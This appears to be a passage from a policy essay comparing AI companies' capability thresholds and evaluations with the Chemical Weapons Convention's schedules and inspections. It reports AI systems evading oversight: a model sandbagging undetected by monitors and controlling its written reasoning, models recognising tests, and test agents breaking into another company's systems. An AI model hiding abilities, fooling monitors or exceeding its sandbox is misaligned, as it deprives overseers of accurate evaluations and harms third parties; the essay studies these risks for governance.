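| Anthropic, CB-2 | It can take the place of world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon from start to finish |

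OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the upper level for new weapons, but they define it differently. OpenAI could rate a model Critical for giving an expert a great deal of help, while Anthropic would place the same model below CB-2 if it could not replace a world-leading specialist.

OpenAI also doesn't rate chemical weapons capability separately. It considers biological threats potentially more severe, so it concentrates on biological tests and uses the results for the combined biological and chemical category. A model's official level for chemical weapons can therefore depend on how well it answers questions about viruses.

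At the High level, OpenAI trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and adds classifiers, separate automated systems that screen for misuse. The Critical level adds safeguards during development, even if only OpenAI's own staff use the model. Anthropic gives its leading CB-1 models protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes one such system, which detects restricted biology requests to Fable 5 and sends them to a model that knows less biology.

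### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It made the classification definite on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

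- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI began with automated tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how close it comes to taking control. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws that were made public after its training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously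 unknown flaws.

The evidence closest to OpenAI's definition came from attacks on real software. The company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of the core of an operating system, and told it to break in. They supervised the work for safety but offered no hints. Astra took over the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the released product's protections. It adapted the attack to the official release after another 12 hours. It also went from an ordinary user's rights on the operating system to full control within 12 hours.

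OpenAI also had the security company Irregular run its own tests. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the "Elite" class.

Irregular's result is hard to reconcile with the classification, because both of OpenAI's conditions require well-protected targets and the first requires many of them. OpenAI's strongest published evidence comes from Astra's attacks on one browser and one operating system in OpenAI's own laboratory. The set-up may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI let Astra work for more than a day with up to 64 subsidiary agents. Even so, OpenAI seems to have chosen the higher level in a doubtful case. This makes the finding more believable, because a higher level brings the company extra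 costs and delays, although a reputation for powerful models can also attract customers.

OpenAI had already paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, when stricter security requirements were in place. Inside the company, it encrypted copies of Astra, limited access to them and began monitoring all work in which Astra uses tools. The monitoring system alerts staff who can stop the work.

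OpenAI at first limited outside access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. The general version refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI itself decided that these safeguards were sufficient, and released the model two days after placing it at the Critical level. That level restricts how a company develops and sells a model, but prohibits neither.

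### Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, its leading model at the time, in September 2026. In its Transparency Hub, which summarises the tests of each model, Anthropic (2026) treats Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model and concludes that it does not reach CB-2.

Placing Opus 5.5 at CB-1 required little new judgement, since Anthropic had already put the earlier Opus 5 at that level. On three automated tests related to CB-1, Opus 5.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model at the same level.

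CB-2 is harder to test because testers can't ask a model to make a new weapon and see whether it works. Instead, they look at whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. For frontier models, Anthropic combines automated tests with tests involving human experts and participants. In May 2026 it added an automated test in which a model designs sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions. The smaller Haiku 5.5 beat two stronger models at predicting the properties of sequences in one part of an RNA test, but it struggled to design new sequences and complete long research tasks. Anthropic counted these weaknesses as evidence that the model could not replace human experts.

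Anthropic's staff make the final judgement about a model's capability level, and that judgement has become less certain. *Claude Fable 5* places the related model Mythos 5 below CB-2 but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, assesses the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was also below CB-2. MCNAIR points out that the finding depends heavily on labor-intensive tests. An outside group would struggle to repeat these tests without access to the same experts, participants and unrestricted model. MCNAIR worked from what Anthropic had published, so it could check whether the conclusion followed from the evidence but not whether the evidence was complete.

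Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 ASL-3 protections and broader limits than Opus 5 had. The extra limits cover biology research that could be used for good or harm, so they also affect legitimate scientists. Sonnet 5.5 kept the narrower limits because Anthropic rated it well below Opus 5.5 at developing new weapons. Applying different restrictions to models at the same level is sensible when one is much closer to the next threshold, but it means a user or regulator can't tell from the label "CB-1" exactly which safeguards a model has.

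### Why a capability test is weaker evidence than a chemical assay

A laboratory that detects sarin in a sample has strong evidence that sarin is there, and a second laboratory can repeat the analysis. A capability test measures how a model behaves on a particular day with particular instructions and tools, so it may miss an ability the model has.

Astra refused many of the biology questions that OpenAI uses to test for the High level, so OpenAI calculated each score twice, once counting refusals as failures and once as successes. It based the thresholds on the performance of human experts.

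| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the third test, Astra scores below the threshold under one count and above it under the other, and its real ability could be anywhere in between. OpenAI used the higher figures, which put three of the four results above the threshold, and as a precaution it treated Astra as High.

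For the Critical level, OpenAI also tested a version of Astra that it had trained to be helpful without refusing. Neither version reached the threshold on any of the four current tests. The closest result was on predicting which variants of a virus shell will package successfully, where Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and consulted 14 outside experts on three of them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran other tests before the release. Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on two virology tests but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another biology test.

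Caputo and colleagues point out that a capability test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do. A model's abilities can be "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in closely related ones, so a low score on one task reveals little about related tasks. Scores can also overstate capability. Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench may partly reflect memory, and OpenAI retired one protein test after finding that early versions of a model could infer the number of correct answers from a variable name in the test software.

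Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use, even when it did not mention this in its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the finding in *Claude Opus 4.6* (thezvi). He agreed with Anthropic that this awareness had not yet distorted the results much, but he expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

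OpenAI's experiments with Astra make this a more serious concern. When told to do badly on purpose, Astra could do so without being caught, even by monitoring systems built to detect it. It has also become better at controlling the written reasoning that those systems read. In one experiment, testers gave models arbitrary rules about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI asked for the evasion, so they show that Astra could hide an ability but not that it hid one in the biology tests.

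A model's level can also change after its release. Developers can give an old model new tools or more computing power for each answer. Someone may discover a new jailbreak, or a more skilled group may decide to misuse the model. Caputo and colleagues want companies to reassess released models after such changes. To save work, they suggest grouping models trained on similar amounts of data and compute and testing one from each group, though they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether similar models respond alike.

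Most of these weaknesses affect negative results. Astra's attack on a released browser proves that it has the ability about as firmly as a chemical analysis proves that a sample contains a poison. The finding that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 is a claim that an ability is absent, and a model that fails every test may still have the ability. An analyst can add a missing poison to the instrument's library and rerun the sample, but nobody has a comparable list of everything a model might be able to do.

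### The Oxford proposal for common tiers

Companies define their capability levels differently. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which describes a meeting of AI developers, officials and experts from the nuclear and aviation industries, notes that the various kinds of threshold have no universally accepted definitions.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, brought together specialists from government, industry, universities and civil society to begin work on a common standard. In the resulting memo, Caputo and colleagues propose tiers based on expected harm, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For example, they suggest that society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm from a model but not a 5% chance.

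Besides the model's capability, a developer making that estimate would have to consider who might misuse the model, how skilled those people are, and how likely they are to steal it or defeat its safeguards. Companies are poorly placed to survey terrorist groups, so Caputo and colleagues want governments to supply some of this information.

They prefer numerical estimates where possible. If the numbers were too uncertain, developers would describe a set of harmful scenarios, make the full occurrence of a scenario the top tier, and treat partial signs of it as lower tiers. Developers would sort models by capability alone, as the companies' present levels do, only if scenarios did not work either.

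Numerical tiers are easiest to set in cybersecurity. Organisations already report attacks, which gives analysts a baseline, and AI should cause small incidents in weak systems before it causes large ones in strong systems. Tiers would be much harder to set for new biological or chemical weapons, because there are few past attacks to count and the first one might be catastrophic.

The Oxford proposal also includes safety margins, so a model close to a threshold would go into the higher tier. The margin would be wider where tests are less accurate or the possible harm is greater. This rule might have put Mythos 5 at CB-2, since Anthropic found the judgement much less clear than before.

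Developers would classify a model before training, based on its planned compute and data, and again during training, after training, after adding safeguards, and after release if circumstances change. The first classification, which is a forecast, would already determine how well they must protect the model from theft.

Caputo and colleagues do not settle whether developers should be free to choose any safeguards that reduce the risk enough, or whether a regulator should prescribe them. Free choice would reward companies for inventing cheaper protections, but prescribed safeguards would be safer while nobody can measure how well each one works. The paper also gives no figure for how much risk the public should accept. A larger Oxford group (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) later compared developers' frameworks with international risk-management standards in *Safety frameworks and standards*.

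### Who should set the levels

Developers have good reasons to run the tests themselves. They know their models best, and they can examine versions that nobody else is allowed to use. They can also act quickly. OpenAI took 25 days from its first warning about Astra to the definite classification, compared with 600 days for the Novichok amendment. In the Astra report alone, OpenAI retired several tests because models had nearly reached the maximum score or the tests had other faults. If a legislature wrote particular tests into law, they would be out of date within a year or two.

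But a company that sets its own levels can move them. Anthropic's earlier definition of CB-2 covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Under version 3.3 of its policy, a model reaches CB-2 only if it can do the work of world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* (thezvi) that it is a weakening, because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that a shortage of top specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

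His criticism became stronger when Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 under the new wording. The company said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which is close to the old definition, but still placed it below CB-2. Anthropic may have had sound technical reasons for changing the definition, since "significant help" is vague. But it made the change shortly before its models approached the threshold, and no outside body had to approve it.

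The evidence behind a decision can also be thin. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do without human help, examined this conclusion in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It found that the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The employees knew the work well, but their employer wanted to release the model.

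Commercial pressure is likely to be strongest for the most capable models, which are also the riskiest. Caputo and colleagues conclude that companies should not decide alone how much danger everyone else must accept. Participants at the Oxford meeting agreed that the present division of work between companies, governments and outside assessors is probably not the best. Developers' speed and expertise justify letting them run the tests, but are a much weaker reason to let them redefine a level without outside approval.

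In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who assess models from within the company. These evaluators could see much more than MCNAIR could in published reports or Irregular could with its own tests. They could learn which tests a company had dropped, work with unrestricted versions of a model and follow the discussion of a borderline case. An embedded evaluator could have questioned the survey of 16 employees before the release instead of afterwards. A company could still overrule these evaluators, so their influence depends largely on whether they can choose their own tests and publish a disagreement without the company's permission.

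## Which features carry over from chemicals to AI

A chemical company above the inspection threshold has to let the OPCW in, whereas an AI company can choose whether to admit embedded evaluators. That legal duty is one of several features of the convention, and lawmakers could copy some without the others. Several would suit any technology in which the same equipment can make both harmless and dangerous products. Others work only because chemicals are physical and countable and the most dangerous ones have little commercial value.

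### A ban defined by purpose

The general-purpose criterion carries over well to deliberate misuse but badly to accidents. A law could forbid training, adapting or running a model to make weapons of mass destruction or attack essential services. Such a rule needs no list of models, so it would apply to new models immediately, just as the chemical ban applied to Novichok agents before governments listed them. Part of the rule already exists, because the convention forbids developing a chemical weapon with any tool, including software.

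The exception for permitted purposes is harder to copy. An inspector can compare a plant's stock of phosgene with the amount it needs to make plastics. But a general-purpose model's stated purpose is to help with almost anything, so almost any ability fits it. The comparison still works for narrow systems. For example, a bank's customer-service model doesn't need virus genomes, so an inspector who found them in its training data would have good reason to ask why they were there.

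A model's purpose can also change without visible signs, whereas inspectors can find shells filled with phosgene. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, points out that armed forces could use a model built for logistics or surveillance to choose targets. According to *Mind the Gap* (2024), commercial AI developers already work with armed forces to adapt general models with military data.

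A ban based on purpose does not cover accidents. OpenAI was running a test, a lawful purpose, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. To cover such cases, a law would also need to impose duties of care, such as isolating a model during tests and having staff who can stop it. Bruun raises a related question about autonomous weapons. Unlike chemical weapons, they are not inherently unlawful as a class, so governments must consider whether to regulate how people make decisions rather than a particular technology.

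### Lists that direct inspectors without defining the ban

This separation carries over, and it is probably the most useful feature of the chemical system for AI. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes "governance misspecification", in which lawmakers tie a rule to a proxy for what they care about, such as a compute threshold, and the rule misses its purpose. Keeping the list separate from the ban limits the damage, because a bad proxy then leads to a missed inspection but does not make a dangerous product lawful.

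The entries in an AI schedule would have to be different. A chemical's identity stays the same, but developers replace their models within months, so a list of named models would soon be useless. Researchers have proposed two alternatives.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) recommends listing dangerous abilities, with a controlled test for each. Each test would specify the data, the hardware, the measure of success and the setting in which people would use the model. It should measure what a model can do, since a model may answer questions about weapons without being able to help anyone make one. A list of abilities resembles the schedules' entries for families of chemicals, because it would include every model that fits the description, whatever its size.

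*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes a register of the equipment for making advanced chips. The top tier would include the most advanced chip-printing machines and design software, the second specialised materials, and the third packaging equipment. The paper compares controlling computing power to the convention's control of precursors. The comparison is loose, because a precursor becomes part of the poison, while a chip can be reused to train other models. Chips are more like reaction vessels, so their closest equivalent in the convention is the fourth level, which covers plants because of what their equipment could make.

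Inspectors cannot measure an AI system's abilities the way they weigh chemicals or count chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent for detecting harm in advance. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A list of abilities would therefore help inspectors decide what to check for more reliably than it would help them determine whether a system has those abilities.

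### A declaration threshold below the inspection threshold

This feature carries over to compute with little change. A regulator could use declarations from just below the inspection threshold to see how many models are approaching it and whether smaller models are becoming more capable. The AI Act has thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, but the provider of a model between the two doesn't have to tell regulators that it exists, although it must keep documents for them.

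A declaration threshold also needs rules for what counts toward the total. Chemical companies must add up the output of all the plants on a site, but an AI developer can divide its work among data centres in several countries. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, cites a calculation that a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations. The total should therefore include all the computation used to train a model, wherever it takes place, and cloud companies would have to share information about customers who use more than one provider.

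Unreleased models should count too. A developer could train a large "teacher" model, keep it unreleased, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Under the chemical rules, a plant's production counts whether or not it is sold, and an AI rule could treat models the same way.

Capability levels are less suited to paired thresholds. A regulator can set thresholds for a chemical at one tonne and ten tonnes, but tests cannot measure a tenth of a dangerous ability. A regulator could use early warning signs as the lower threshold, although an ability can appear between tests.

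### A light level for ordinary sites

Brief inspections, like those of ordinary chemical plants, would suit large data centres because they are even easier to convert to a new use than a pesticide plant. A pesticide plant needs different raw materials and probably new safety equipment before it can make a nerve agent. An operator may be able to switch a data centre from answering customers' questions to training a model by loading different software, if the connections between its chips are fast enough.

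The idea carries over less well to small developers. They are too numerous, and many do nothing an inspector could usefully check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that thresholds low enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

### Random selection

Choosing sites at random is useful when inspectors can visit only a small share of them. At the largest AI sites, random selection would be more useful for deciding what to inspect inside the building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with their remote monitoring.

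Inspectors can detect tampering by checking a fairly small random sample of chips. If an operator has tampered with a share *f* of its chips and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of the chips altered, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding one and 300 checks have a 95% chance. These chances are nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. They hold only if inspectors can recognise tampering and the operator has not hidden the altered chips elsewhere.

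Inspectors could sample a training run in a similar way. The developer's computers would save the model's state at regular intervals, and inspectors would rerun a few randomly chosen segments of the training to see whether they reached the same state. Researchers have not yet made this method secure and efficient enough for a treaty.

### Protection of trade secrets

The principle of managed access carries over, but AI companies have more to lose from a leak than chemical companies do. A competitor that learned an ink recipe would still have to build a factory, while someone who copied a model's weights (its parameters) would have the finished product and could use it the same day.

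Fear of losing trade secrets also helped prevent the Biological Weapons Convention from getting inspectors. The American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol in the 1990s for this reason, and the United States rejected the protocol in 2001. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) records a second American objection, that a country could still hide a weapons programme in undeclared facilities.

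AI inspectors may eventually have a tool similar to the software that shows chemical inspectors only matches with scheduled chemicals. Some AI chips have a sealed processing area that could prove to a regulator that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or its data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that these systems do not yet work across the many chips needed to train a leading model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that earlier work on mathematical proofs about AI models protected some information but revealed the model's design.

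Physical inspection is already possible, so governments could begin with trial visits, as they did at chemical factories in the 1980s. Those trials would show which secrets inspectors need to see.

### Lists that governments can amend quickly

The Chemical Weapons Convention's two-thirds voting rule is worth copying, but its timetable is too slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of countries that coordinates export controls, changes its control lists only by consensus. Russia has used that requirement to obstruct updates, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues. Under the convention's two-thirds rule, Russia could only delay the Novichok amendment.

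Even so, the amendment took 600 days. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) estimates that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. At the faster rate, three generations of models could appear before such an amendment took effect.

Governments could avoid much of this delay by dividing the work with a technical body. Governments would decide which abilities belong on the list, since that is a political choice and should change slowly. The technical body would choose and replace the tests, which become obsolete much sooner. Companies would have a right to comment on new tests but could not redefine a level to suit their own models.

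### The most dangerous models are also the most valuable

Sarin has almost no buyers, so the limit of 1 tonne for all Schedule 1 chemicals costs industry very little. The most capable AI models, however, are the ones that customers most want. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore consider AI a harder dual-use problem, and contrast sarin with a cluster of chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. This contrast is accurate for the top level, but it overstates the overall difference between chemicals and AI, because most OPCW inspections concern chemicals or plants with ordinary commercial uses.

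A leading AI model may be both very dangerous and very widely used. If governments applied the chemical guidelines to AI, they would put such a model on the lightest list because of its wide use, despite the danger, just as they put phosgene in Schedule 3. Governments should instead grade AI models by danger and design inspections to limit the cost to business.

A ceiling like the one for Schedule 1 doesn't carry over to AI unless governments are prepared to give up the most capable models. Military interest makes that less likely. Bruun observes that outright bans in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, mostly cover weapons that governments had shown no military interest in.

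The top tier of AI rules could restrict access to particular abilities and leave the rest of a model on the market. This is an advantage over chemicals such as sarin, whose toxicity cannot be removed before sale. OpenAI, for example, could sell Astra to the public while limiting its advanced cyber abilities to a small group. This works only while the company keeps the weights to itself and its safeguards resist attack.

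### Chemicals run out and weights do not

A mass balance can account for an ink maker's thiodiglycol because each tonne is in only one place. This method doesn't carry over to a model's weights, which can be copied many times without changing the original. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Even if an inspector watches a company delete one copy, the inspector can't prove that no others exist.

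Material accounting is therefore of little use for models. It works much better for chips, which have serial numbers and are expensive to make. Inspectors could also try a mass balance for the computing done at a site:

computing capacity × time = declared training + declared use of finished models + idle time

A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips running at half their maximum speed could perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ in 30 days. If the operator's records account for only 2.1 × 10²⁵, the missing 5 × 10²⁴ would be enough to train a model the size of gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. But that is only a fifth of the total, and chips often run faster or slower than half speed, so an inspector would need accurate meters on the chips to tell a secret training run from an ordinary fluctuation. Those meters still require research.

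### Few sites but expensive inspectors

The OPCW makes about 130 visits a year to some 4,000 ordinary plants, and most of its arguments about quotas and lotteries arise because it has too few visits to cover them all. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, so the top level would contain far fewer sites. If 50 sites worldwide qualified, an organisation that made 200 visits a year could go to each one four times, and it would not need a lottery or a cap on visits to each country at that level.

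Governments might still argue about the number of inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) cites the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963 as one warning from arms control. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides had other disagreements, but even a few visits can be controversial when each one takes foreigners into a sensitive place.

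An AI inspectorate is more likely to be short of staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about half the OPCW's budget. The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years, so it already loses experienced people. Under the same rule, an AI inspectorate would train specialists who then leave to work for the companies it inspects.

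Further down the scale, the shortage of inspections would return. Thousands of people can adapt open-weight models, and no inspectorate could visit them all.

### An illustrative AI schedule

A schedule that accounted for these differences might have four levels, with a general ban on harmful purposes above them. The numbers below are examples, and a model could be on more than one level.

| Level | What it covers | Declaration | Inspection |
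|---|---|---|---|
| A | Models that can give people with basic technical training serious help with a mass-casualty weapon, or break into well-protected systems unaided | Always | Outside evaluators stay at the company |
| B | General-purpose models | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Outside tests and regular visits above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| C | Models trained mainly on biological sequences or data about toxic chemicals | Above 10²¹ FLOP | Outside tests above 10²² FLOP, or above 10²¹ if anyone can download the model |
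| D | Data centres, whatever they do | Above 1,000 H100s or their equivalent | Short visits above 10,000, with sites chosen at random |

Level A depends on capability, and levels B and C use compute to decide which models testers examine first. Level C has lower thresholds because a small model can be dangerous if it specializes in a dangerous subject. *Mind the Gap* notes that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made a similar distinction by setting the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models using biological sequence data.

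The four examples in the next table show how the two measures can disagree.

| Example | By compute alone | By capability alone | Place in the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier general model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Highest tier | Probably highest, but only tests can confirm it | B during training, and also A if tests find a listed ability |
| The smallest version of ESM3, a protein-design model | Lowest tier or none | Disputed | C, with outside tests |
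| gpt-oss-120B after someone adapts it with 5 × 10²² FLOP | Almost the same as before | May be much higher in one field | B, declaration only, and A if tests find a listed ability |
| A data centre with 20,000 H100s that only runs finished models | None, because it trains nothing | Depends on the models it runs | D |

For the frontier model, compute and capability give mostly the same result, but at different times. Level B can require security for the weights from the first day of training, while evaluators can decide whether level A applies only once there is a model to test.

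The clearest disagreement is over ESM3, a model that predicts missing information about a protein's sequence, structure or function. Scientists use it to design new proteins, and anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think present biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

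ESM3 may fall outside the AI Act's rules on "systemic risk", however dangerous it is, because those rules cover only general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model generates language, images or video, but ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues find this odd because the criteria for designating models with systemic risk mention biological sequences.

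Qureshi and colleagues also give a compute figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the small version, but that figure probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. They say the small version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token then gives only 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. If so, the small, downloadable model is below both the EU's lower threshold and the even lower level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require a report. It would still fall under Level C, and testers could download it and begin without visiting anyone.

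The adapted open-weight model is the hardest case for any schedule. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, which here is under 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is far too little for the EU to treat the person who fine-tuned the model as a provider, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's refusals or improves one dangerous skill.

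Level B would technically require a declaration from everyone who adapts such a model, which would produce a flood of useless forms. It would be better to require one only from the original developer, who would also have to test a version fine-tuned for misuse before releasing the weights. The inspection would then happen at the last point when anyone can still prevent the release. The test would miss fine-tuning methods invented later.

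The data centre belongs on level D because its 20,000 chips, at half speed, could perform 10²⁵ operations in about six days. Inspectors would check that it was still only running models, not training them, which they can often tell from its pattern of computing and communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the difference between the two patterns may shrink as developers use more computing after training. If inspectors could no longer tell them apart, they would have to look at which models the site runs, which would make level D much more intrusive.

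### Which precedents researchers prefer

Among recent proposals, the one by Andersson Sundén and colleagues comes closest to recommending the OPCW as a model. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties with many members gave inspections to an international institution in 47.4% of cases, compared with 4.9% for treaties between two countries. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties.

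From this they propose a new organisation structured like the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry. They would model its monitoring on the body that watches for nuclear tests through a worldwide network of sensors. The new network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, with routine inspections of top-level sites as a second layer. An unexplained jump in computing would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

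The treaty data show what governments have agreed to more clearly than what has worked. The automatic trigger is the most valuable part of the proposal because it addresses the reason nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection. But governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as unexplained, and a country could still refuse to let inspectors in.

*Article III* of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites both the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as precedents for a new AI agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* draws on the same two bodies and says chemical verification makes it hard for a country to hide a weapons programme. Syria's programme is strong evidence against that claim, since it may have involved more than 100 undeclared sites.

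*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favors the nuclear model, in which the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits who may have weapons and the IAEA checks nuclear material. The nuclear model suits chips better than the chemical model does, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few facilities, but it suits finished AI models less well because anyone can copy them.

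*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, rejects the nuclear comparison partly for that reason. It argues that AI has no scarce input equivalent to plutonium, that smugglers already get advanced chips into China, and that AI's strategic value rises gradually rather than all at once with a first weapon. It prefers bodies that set standards for widely used technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) also think AI is difficult to control because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity.

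These objections are weaker against the chemical convention, which has never relied on materials being scarce. Phosgene and acetone are common, and the treaty lets companies make as much of them as they like. Routine chemical inspections already partly resemble the industrial regulation that AI Frontiers recommends. The objection about copying still applies, and standards bodies have no better answer to it.

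*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a framework convention, a treaty that normally begins with broad commitments and leaves details to later agreements. The proposed convention would combine a wide scope with specific obligations on issues where governments already agree. This structure resembles the division between the chemical ban and its annexes, but governments could sign the AI convention before settling the inspection rules, at the risk of never settling them.

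The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a programme of more than 50,000 workers that stayed secret until defectors revealed it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues conclude that any AI agreement will need robust verification. But their account of Syria also shows that verification is not enough when a powerful country protects the violator.

Many technical studies set aside this political problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, examines how to find chips, rule out large training runs and confirm test results, but assumes that governments are strongly committed to cooperation. Critics discussed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) doubt that assumption, because governments do not agree about AI's dangers the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.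 The comparison with chemical weapons has the same weakness, since armies had used poison gas in two major wars before governments finished the convention.

The Alva Myrdal Centre is even more pessimistic about military AI. It argues that verified treaties require both sides to trust each other while feeling vulnerable, and that the period of such trust around the end of the Cold War is over. Governments would have to recreate those conditions rather than wait for them.

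An AI agreement might not have to last as long as the chemical one. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) argues that the aim should be to gain time for research on controlling advanced AI, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. A temporary agreement could survive some flaws that would ruin a permanent one, such as compute thresholds that gradually become less effective. Many undetected violations would still ruin it, because a single secret project might produce the model that the agreement was meant to delay.
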